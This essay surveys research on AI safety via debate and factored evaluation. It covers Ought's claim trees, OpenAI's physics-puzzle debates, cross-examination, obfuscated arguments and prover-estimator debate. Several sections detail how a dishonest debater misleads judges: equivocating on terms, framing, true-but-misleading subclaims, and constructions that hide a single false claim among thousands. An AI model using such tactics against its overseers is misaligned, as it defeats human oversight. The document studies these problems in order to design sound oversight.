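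Words can also change meaning between steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that an argument may define the same term differently in different subclaims, and that people who judge only the lowest level of a tree might not catch it. Ought's judges checked the root step too, but they didn't see the quotations under the subclaims. If the tree about the activists had included the subclaim "The activists are kids," one judge could have accepted it in the sense of immature adults. The judge of the root claim could then have taken it to mean schoolchildren, even though both judged their own step sensibly.

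### Evidence that no single sentence contains

True claims could fail because the evidence for them was spread over too much text. One review describes a film about a woman, Ruth, who puts up with indifference and hostility until she snaps. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole gives the impression that the film is good, but the reviewer doesn't say so in any one sentence, so an expert who wants to prove that the reviewer liked the film has no short passage to quote.

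Similarly, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs on the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. A few short quotations from those paragraphs won't have the same effect on a judge as reading them in full.

Ought listed ambiguous or indirect evidence as a cause in six of the 12 false negatives, and thought some of them reflected a fundamental limitation of small trees. The evidence for this is thin, because in five of the six Ought also blamed something else, such as a badly defined claim or an overly specific subclaim. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 false negatives, and better checking of the trees could have prevented some of those.

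### Why true claims fail more often in bigger trees

Even with good evidence and careful experts, the weakest-link rule can reject many true claims. Suppose a true claim has four sound steps, and judges accept each one 95% of the time, independently. The chance that all four pass is only about 81%, so the rule rejects almost one true claim in five. A false claim can also be rejected at any of its sound steps, and it passes only if the judges accept its unsound step too. If they accept that step 40% of the time, the false claim passes at most 40% of the time, however good the rest of the argument is. The rule can therefore give high precision with low recall.

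Ought's judges did worse than 95%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, half of the true claims passed. If the steps were independent and equally likely to pass, each would have passed about 85% of the time.

Larger trees make the problem much worse. Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would eventually be able to establish many more claims than a tree of depth 2, and that people could use such trees to judge claims about whole collections of books. If every claim above the lowest level has three subclaims, the number of steps roughly triples with each level:

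| Depth | Steps | True claims accepted, if each step passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 81% |
| 3 | 13 | 51% |
| 4 | 40 | 13% |
| 5 | 121 | 0.2% |

To accept 81% of true claims at depth 5, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 600. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that checking everything also becomes laborious, since a tree of depth d has qᵈ leaves when each claim splits into q parts.

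The table is probably too pessimistic, because real errors tend to occur together. A vague root claim can cause trouble at several steps of the same tree, and errors concentrated in a few trees do less harm than the same number spread over many. Steps in a larger tree may also be simpler, so judges might accept sound ones much more reliably. Ought's comparison of depths 1 and 2 was too small to show whether they do.

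### The proposed remedies

Ought suggested several changes, none of which it had tried:

- The second expert could write rebuttals as claims, each with its own supporting quotations and a rebuttal of its own. Someone could then point out the gap in the argument about the film banned in China.
- Experts could make each step simpler, which requires larger trees.
- Several people could review a root claim before anyone builds a tree for it, and review the tree before judges see it.
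- Judges could have clearer instructions, more practice and feedback.
- Deeper trees could give experts room to explain indirect evidence, such as the paragraph about Ruth.

The suggestions for larger trees conflict with the weakest-link rule, because every additional step is another chance to reject a true claim. Larger trees would help only if the steps got easier at a faster rate than their number grew, or if Ought also replaced the rule. A less strict rule would accept more true claims, but also more false ones that have only one bad step.

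Later experiments on debate let the experts explain themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, using quotations and the debaters' own arguments. They were significantly more accurate when two people argued for opposite answers than when a single consultant, who might be defending the wrong answer, argued alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises this and related work less favourably, noting that earlier debates of the same kind had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, and that debate stopped being effective when GPT-4 replaced the strong human debaters. The judges in the 2023 study also read far more than Ought's did. They followed the whole debate, and debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds of about 1,300 characters each.

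Nobody appears to have since published a study in which people judge single steps of a tree deeper than Ought's. Owain Evans announced Ought's results on the online forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had become of the further experiments. Ought's *Updates*, its list of announcements and reports, includes no later test of claim trees. By October 2020, Ought was working on Elicit, then a forecasting tool, and Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still counted factored evaluation among its "yet unproven approaches".

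Deeper trees exist, but language models build and judge them. For example, *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has one model generate arguments for and against a claim, then arguments for and against those, to whatever depth the user sets, and another model compare them. This removes the cost of hiring judges for 121 steps, but it doesn't show whether people who each see one step would reach better verdicts at depth 5 than at depth 1.

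## Debating physics problems one disputed claim at a time

Checking every step of a depth-5 tree can take 121 separate judgments. In a debate, two debaters who know the subject start by disagreeing about the root claim, follow their disagreement down through the subclaims, and ask a judge to rule on the last subclaim they dispute. They pass through only five steps, so most of the tree goes unread. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems, with two copies of a model as the debaters.

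In the debate game, each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whoever gave the most true and useful information. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali only had to be better than Alaska. Unlike the judge of the Tenerife advice, who had to think of Madeira, this judge doesn't have to think of Bali, because a rival who wants to win will mention it.

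The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who makes a false claim anywhere can expect the opponent to dispute it, so the one path the debaters take through the tree is evidence about all the others.

A judge who gives only one verdict also has only one chance to err. If judges were right about 95% of steps, a debate over a depth-5 tree would come out right 95% of the time, whereas the weakest-link rule would accept only 0.2% of true claims. This comparison overstates debate's advantage, because a dishonest debater will steer towards the step that judges find most confusing, so the result depends on judges' accuracy on the hardest step rather than their average accuracy. The honest debater also has to know where the opponent's false step is.

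For some problems, the mistake is easy to find. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to a million. Bob asks how many there are up to half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

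### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits, with search programs as debaters and a small neural network as the judge. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six of the image's 784. The judge then chose which of the two digits fitted those pixels better, and the debater arguing for that digit won.

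The network had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. Its accuracy was much higher when the debaters chose them:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar names the lie in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar tried all nine wrong digits on every image and won if any of them worked. Even so, the honest debater usually won, because it knew the lie and could choose pixels that counted against that digit. When the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the judge was leaning towards, the honest debater had to rule out all nine with the same few pixels. About half of the gain disappeared with six pixels, and more than two-thirds with four.

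Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The people writing rebuttals for Ought had the same difficulty with quotations.

These conditions favour honesty in that neither debater can lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel. If Alice said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye and Bob didn't use his pixel to disprove the colour, he was in effect admitting that the spot was green. Lying was extremely difficult, but these were informal games among people who knew how to play.

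Irving and colleagues were less sure about long debates. They imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. An amateur can judge a game of Go in roughly this way, by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But they suspected that people who judged arguments a few statements at a time would make more mistakes.

### Harder questions, and a 90% target

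In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on questions that its judges found confusing. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, they used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require an understanding of physics but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a worse answer by any means that might work. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

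Good questions were hard to find because smart, attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to be sure of the answer and able to explain it. A question about slinkies failed because, although videos showed what the toy does, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Other questions seemed suitable until somebody tried to write the dishonest argument and found that it was quite reasonable.

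The team first planned a more conventional experiment, comparing the accuracy of online workers who read debates with that of people who read nothing, or only a single explanation that might be wrong. The workers rushed, but even very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team concluded that it needed better debate rules more than better statistics. It aimed for reliable judgments because the theory requires honesty to have a systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show one.

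### How dishonest debaters got away

In these early debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. The judge then had to track several open questions and couldn't easily tell who was avoiding which. Debates tended to turn into each side repeating its most persuasive point.

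The dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were true within that breakdown. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this breakdown did worse than one who presented their own. The new rules therefore required both debaters to write at the same time, make their own case, and attack the other's.

### One claim and one objection

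Under the new rules, each round is about one claim and one objection to it:

- Each debater supports their side with two to four subclaims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection at the top, can have at most 250 characters.
- Each debater then has another 250 characters for objections, either to particular subclaims or to the way they fit together.
- The debaters concede or challenge each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
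- One challenged objection, with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round. This is recursion.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. To be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection came next.

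A round can have up to 1,000 characters, not counting any cross-examination, so five rounds are about as long as one of the film reviews that Ought hid from its judges. The physics judges could look at the whole debate, but they were supposed to use the earlier rounds only to understand what the last claim meant.

The judges were also told to assume that one debater never lied or misled. This makes judging much easier, since a single clear lie settles the debate and anything both debaters accept counts as true. The assumption may be false when models are still learning to debate. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty will still be the best strategy as long as judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one. But if judges reward only complete honesty, a model that lies slightly less than before may get no credit, which would make honesty hard to learn gradually.

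People may find it unnatural to decide a whole debate on one small claim. If Bob makes a moving argument and a weak one, and Alice refutes the weak one, Irving and colleagues expect judges to be tempted to side with Bob anyway. Judges also can't infer much from a debater objecting instead of conceding, because a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should make any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

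### Two primes "between 5 and 10"

The new rules stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they could still change what their words meant. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20, which is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To reach nine, the dishonest debater needs subclaims that add up to it, for example that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second subclaim is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first, because there are only four primes up to 10. The next round is about that disagreement.

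The dishonest debater now has to find five primes up to 10. They can say that there are three up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10". Whether this works depends on whether 5 lies between 5 and 10:

| Does 5 count? | Primes "between 5 and 10" | Are there two? | Do the subclaims add up to five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because they count 5 twice |
| No | 7 | No | Yes |

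Neither reading makes the argument work, but the dishonest debater can use both. If the next round is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10, the debater says that 5 counts. A judge who looks only at that claim counts 5 and 7 and accepts it, because the double counting happened a round earlier. If the next round is instead about whether the subclaims add up, the debater says that 5 obviously doesn't count. The judge's verdict is sensible in either case, but the debater wins with a count that is one too high.

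Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater from just after the debater wrote the subclaims. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is disputed, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. In the example, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. It answers that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the count, since 7 is the only such prime, and shows the judge the copy's answer. If the copy had said that 5 counts, the honest debater would have disputed the addition.

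The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the one question and one answer, of up to 200 characters each, that a debater chooses to show. A debater may put the same question to about ten separate copies and pick the most useful answer. If a dishonest debater contradicts themselves in one answer out of five, ten independent copies will produce at least one contradiction 89% of the time. The same rule can hurt an honest but careless debater. If one answer in fifty is badly worded, the opponent has an 18% chance of getting a damaging quotation, and the judge has been told that only one side can be lying.

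### What counts as the iceberg

In the real debates, the phrases that caused trouble seemed much clearer than "between". In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

The debater used "the iceberg" in two senses and defended whichever one suited the claim under attack. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the tub needn't overflow, because the air that used to take up space below the waterline has gone. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would raise the water, but its displacement doesn't increase.

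The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge. Barnes and colleagues' sample explanation takes about 220 characters, nearly all of a round's allowance for objections, and they found that such explanations didn't work reliably. With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air, then attacks whichever claim the answer contradicts. If the copy dodges, the honest debater can rephrase the question and eventually quote the evasion to the judge.

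Human debaters can't be copied, so they need a substitute for copying. One substitute is to let a debater who gets an unexpected answer return to the round in which the disputed phrase appeared. The opponent then specifies what the phrase means, and the two replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

In another version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. When Alice suspects Bob of shifting his meaning, Bob's partner returns, reads the debate only up to the disputed phrase, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a good reason to make an accusation even if it suspects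 nothing.

When copies of a model are cross-examined, the model does best if they agree with one another and the opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players who must match their teammates without secret signals. They think the game may have no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

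### How much evidence there is

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several examples. They do not report how often judges were right under the new rules, so there is no evidence that the rules met the 90% target. The team had also tested the rules mostly on its own members, which is a sensible way to find flaws quickly but weak evidence of how strangers would judge.

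The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* followed the entire exchange, so the results don't show whether people can judge the last claim on its own. The 2026 persuasion experiment that limited an AI's throughput is relevant to the character limits. Such limits probably restrain a dishonest debater, but they also restrain the honest one, who needed 220 characters to explain one ambiguity about an iceberg.

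In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still assumed that people, or models that simulate them, would reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge. In a structured debate, those are the narrow questions at the end. A direct test would show one group only the last claim and objection from many debates, show another group the whole transcripts, and compare how often each group was right.

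Even a good result on physics puzzles might not carry over to harder work, because the physics team deliberately chose questions with one clearly right answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation as an example of work that people struggle to assess. Such a report can depend on many judgments about what is important.

### When every claim is true

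A debater can also mislead with true subclaims. In an invented example, the dishonest debater argues that the water level falls when the ice cube melts, because ice shrinks as it melts and the air in the bubble escapes. Both subclaims are true, but the level stays the same. Part of the cube was above the surface, and a floating cube displaces the same weight of water that it melts into.

Recursion doesn't help if the honest debater has to dispute one of the subclaims, because neither subclaim is wrong. Barnes's team later dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and make the narrow claim that part of the cube was above the water. The same move would have exposed the gap in the argument about the film banned in China.

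The extra question works well when a debater can name something that is missing, but less well when the disagreement is about how much things matter. Suppose two debaters agree on all the facts: Tenerife is warmer than Madeira, Madeira is cheaper, and the traveller has been to Tenerife before. If the honest debater chooses the extra question, the next two rounds are still about which destination is better. In the end the judge has to weigh the destinations, which is the judgment the debate was supposed to make easier.

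With three facts, that isn't much of a burden. A round holds at most four subclaims a side, so with forty facts the judge would have to rely on a debater's summary, though the opponent could challenge any part of it. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. A judge can check one disputed item in a list of costs and trust the total. A reader's impression of the paragraph about Ruth's bad day isn't a sum of judgments about its sentences, so being right about any one sentence would not settle whether the reviewer liked the film.

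The extra question therefore restores some of what the judge loses by not seeing the whole argument, but only what a debater can state as a short objection. The judge still has to weigh that objection. The question also covers only one round, so the judge could still miss a word that changes meaning between rounds.

### Loops, confident guesses and linked claims

Barnes's team also fixed problems with how debates progressed and how it scored them. If chance decides which debater chooses the next claim to dispute, a dishonest debater can ask the same question on each of their turns, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can understand. The team therefore introduced recursion payments, which make a debater give up a little of their score to choose where the debate goes next, so repeating a question lowers their score each time. If only one debater is willing to give up the points,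 that debater chooses. If both are willing, chance decides between them, and if neither is, the debate ends.

Probabilities need a different fix. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, which is correct, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because debaters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one about −0.18, because exaggerating gains the dishonest debater a tiny amount when the claim is true and loses them far more in the 2% of cases in which it is false.

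Even honest probabilities can mislead when claims are linked. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows for other reasons that they can't both be, but has no idea which is false. If they give each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats A and B as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. So the team made each answer conditional on the earlier ones. The honest debater gives A a probability of 50%, and gives B a probability of 0% if A is true. The chance that both are true is then

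P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.5 × 0 = 0.

This lets the honest debater say precisely what they know, but it doesn't help them decide whether to dispute A or B in the next round, a choice they may face many times in a long argument.

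## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit an honest one's uncertainty about which claim to dispute. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people could often build arguments that do this. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but neither can find that step with a feasible amount of effort.

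### A number with two unknown factors

A simple example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two very large primes, which are extremely hard to find. Showing that they exist is much easier, because a quick test can establish that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. The honest debater presents such a test and a proof that it works. The proof consists of the claim that a certain lemma is true and the claim that the lemma implies the test is always right when it labels a number composite.

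The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably identify a false claim could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

Strictly, the range has to end at the square root of RSA-2048. One factor is below the square root and the other above it, so without that limit the honest debater could always name a false half at the first split.

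In the debate about how many primes there are up to a million, the opponent could identify the false half by counting the primes in each. Irving and colleagues assumed in their theory that debaters had unlimited computing power, which would also let them factor RSA-2048. Real debaters would have to guess which half contains the factor. If it is equally likely to be in either half at every split, the chance of still being in the right range after ten guesses is less than one in a thousand. The debate will almost certainly end with the judge checking a true claim that some smaller range contains no factor.

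The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere that nobody can find. Any step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest argument, so the judge can tell the two apart only by checking a great many steps. If people had time to check that many, they wouldn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

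Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could explain that finding an error in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Suppose the judge at first gives each argument a 50% chance of containing an error. If a competent search of the proof would find an error 99% of the time, a fruitless search lowers that chance to about 1%. The judge learns almost nothing from a fruitless search for the factors, since it would fail whether or not they existed. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes added that the proof is fairly short. But not every honest argument is so easy to search, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

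### One false claim, however large the tree

Barnes and Christiano also show how to hide a flaw using only logic. In their construction, A ⇒ F means "A implies F" and is false only if A is true and F is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend F, which is false. They choose a proposition A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true. They then make two claims:

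- A
- A ⇒ F

F is false, so the claims A and A ⇒ F cannot both be true. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true because its premise is false. If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false. Exactly one of the claims is therefore false, but neither debater knows which.

The dishonest debater now supports each claim with two more, using new propositions B and C that also have a 50% chance of being true:

- To support A, they claim B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
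- To support A ⇒ F, they claim C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Exactly one of these four claims is false:

| Is A true? | New proposition | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A is false, A ⇒ F is true, and so are both claims that support it, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If A is false and B is true, B ⇒ A is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is then true because its premise is false. If A and B are both false, B ⇒ A is true, so (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A has a true premise and a false conclusion and is false. If A is true, A ⇒ F is false, and the same reasoning applies with C in place of B.

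If A, B and C are independent, each row of the table has a probability of one in four. The debater can split any claim S in the same way, into P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S, where P is a new proposition. If S is true, both parts are true. If S is false, only the first part is false when P is true, and only the second is false when P is false. Each round doubles the number of claims without adding a false one, so it halves the chance that a randomly checked claim is the false one. After n rounds that chance is 1/2ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

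The debater could support A with the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A. But B might be false even when A is true, which would give the opponent another false claim to find.

Checking all 1,024 claims doesn't help much either, because under the weakest-link rule a single mistaken rejection would also make an honest tree of the same size fail.

Random checks work better on arguments that can go wrong only through many errors. If one claim in 1,000 is false, 30 random checks find it 3% of the time. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of the claims are false, 30 checks of an argument with a wrong conclusion would find a false claim about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't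 be justified by either kind of argument. Later protocols build on this distinction.

### Two pipes, an iceberg and a ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano also give a looser recipe for debates in ordinary language, such as one about icebergs, where nobody argues with nested implications. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. Eventually, they are either defending something true or have collected so many useful false assumptions that the answer is easy to defend.

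Barnes and colleagues describe a similar, earlier case from 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

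A judge might still prefer the argument about perpetual motion because it is simpler. But the team thought that comparing the overall strength of two arguments was less likely to work than structured debate when the judge doesn't understand the subject.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without going through every claim, and at the early splits in the argument tree they couldn't tell which half contained the flaw.

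They then looked for features that would distinguish such arguments from honest ones. The steps of an obfuscated argument aren't the debater's real reasons for believing the answer, but this is often true of honest arguments too, because an honest expert may have reached the answer through intuition and shortcuts and has to replace them with steps that a judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long, and one wrong step can invalidate them, but two partly written honest argument trees had the same features. One already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The other had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge.

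In the honest trees, the debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of a lowest-level claim was about 100% versus 96%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect.

Three dishonest trees and two unfinished honest ones are not much evidence, and the people who thought the flaws were hard to find belonged to the same project as those who built the trees. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. She told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that it hadn't established the problem firmly enough that others had to believe it. She has since said it is plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, and that the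 honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a single error mattered less.

### Knowing an answer without being able to defend it

Experts debating honestly can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that makes a layperson 90% sure. Their argument may be short because it uses sophisticated concepts. Replacing those concepts with simpler ones may produce a very long argument whose structure no longer matches what the experts know. Their knowledge then gives them little help in finding a flaw in it.

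Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute one of those figures. But a model that learns efficiently will have retained the rule but not the individual cases, so neither debater can tell which figure is wrong.

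*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows in a formal model how an argument whose flaw neither side can find removes the savings from recursion. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so a full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, one side writes out its 1,000 steps, the other picks a wrong one, and they expand only that one, so they need about 2,000 steps. But if neither side knows which step is wrong, the honest debater may have to expand all of them, which again takes a million steps.

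### What debate can verify in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them or to check a solution. It models the judge, a person who can check only small steps, as a fast program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate with such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. In NEXP, every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, but the proof may be exponentially long. Copies of a debater can answer questions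 about any part of such a proof, so nobody has to write it all down.

If the debaters are fast programs too, Barnes and Christiano think judges can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to write out in full, which the judge can check quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error.

Barnes and Christiano expected debaters to have limited power, but hoped that models would find clever ways to represent enormous arguments and could unpack the relevant part for a judge. They came to see this as too optimistic. A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand in language the judge understands, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes agreed that this works and is close to how she would run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments that the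 debaters have time to write, and the original aim was to verify much larger ones.

### The same problem without an opponent

Iterated amplification has a similar problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. A person may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, as Barnes explained in reply to another reader.

Suppose the person divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of RSA-2048 into 1,024 ranges and asks the model whether each one contains a prime factor of RSA-2048. The model can't work this out, so it answers "no" every time. It is right about 1,023 of the ranges, an accuracy of 99.9%. Although nobody has tried to deceive anyone, the person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that RSA-2048 is prime.

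A good decomposition that leads to a right answer can look just like this one. According to Barnes, people can't always tell the two apart without unpacking the entire tree. In this example, the person could avoid the mistake if the model flagged that it was guessing, but may not be able to tell whether a model's confidence is justified.

### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

An honest debater who suspects that an argument is obfuscated could make that suspicion the next subject of the debate. A reader of *Debate update* suggested this, and Barnes called it the obvious next step. It would work for RSA-2048, because the honest debater can explain why the number's factors are hard to find but errors in a short proof are easy to find.

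Barnes doubted that it would work in general, because an expert may be unable to defend their reasons for suspicion step by step. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems might say that one approach feels messy and another feels cleaner. Barnes told Filan that she might notice a suspicious argument in mechanics, where arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge with no experience of the subject has this problem in every debate, and the dishonest debater can report the opposite feeling as confidently as the honest one.

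## Protocols that reject arguments too fragile to check

A debater who can't find the flaw in an argument may still be able to show that the argument is fragile, meaning that one error anywhere would overturn it. Under two recent protocols, a debater whose argument is too fragile loses, whether or not the conclusion is true. Dishonest debaters then gain little by hiding a flaw, but some honest debaters also lose.

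An earlier design, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), dealt with hidden flaws by giving up recursion. An honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computing even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and a person makes a fixed number of judgments however long the argument is. However, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The paper's example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. The debaters would have to work through every passage, but a person would read only a few sentences.

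### Asking the doubter for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that brings recursion back. One debater, the prover, defends a claim, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. The current rules are in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, they work roughly like this:

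1. Alice answers the root question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is right.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives joint probabilities for the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false. Three subclaims have eight combinations.
4. An aggregation rule, agreed in advance, turns Bob's new probabilities into a probability for the claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it and he gains it.
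5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In earlier debates, Bob had to find Alice's false subclaim. Here, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, which she can't do if neither of them knows where the flaw is.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but he doesn't know which one. If each range is equally likely, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and all ten together a zero chance. He had already given Alice's original claim a probability of zero, so the two probabilities agree and she gains nothing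 from comparing them.

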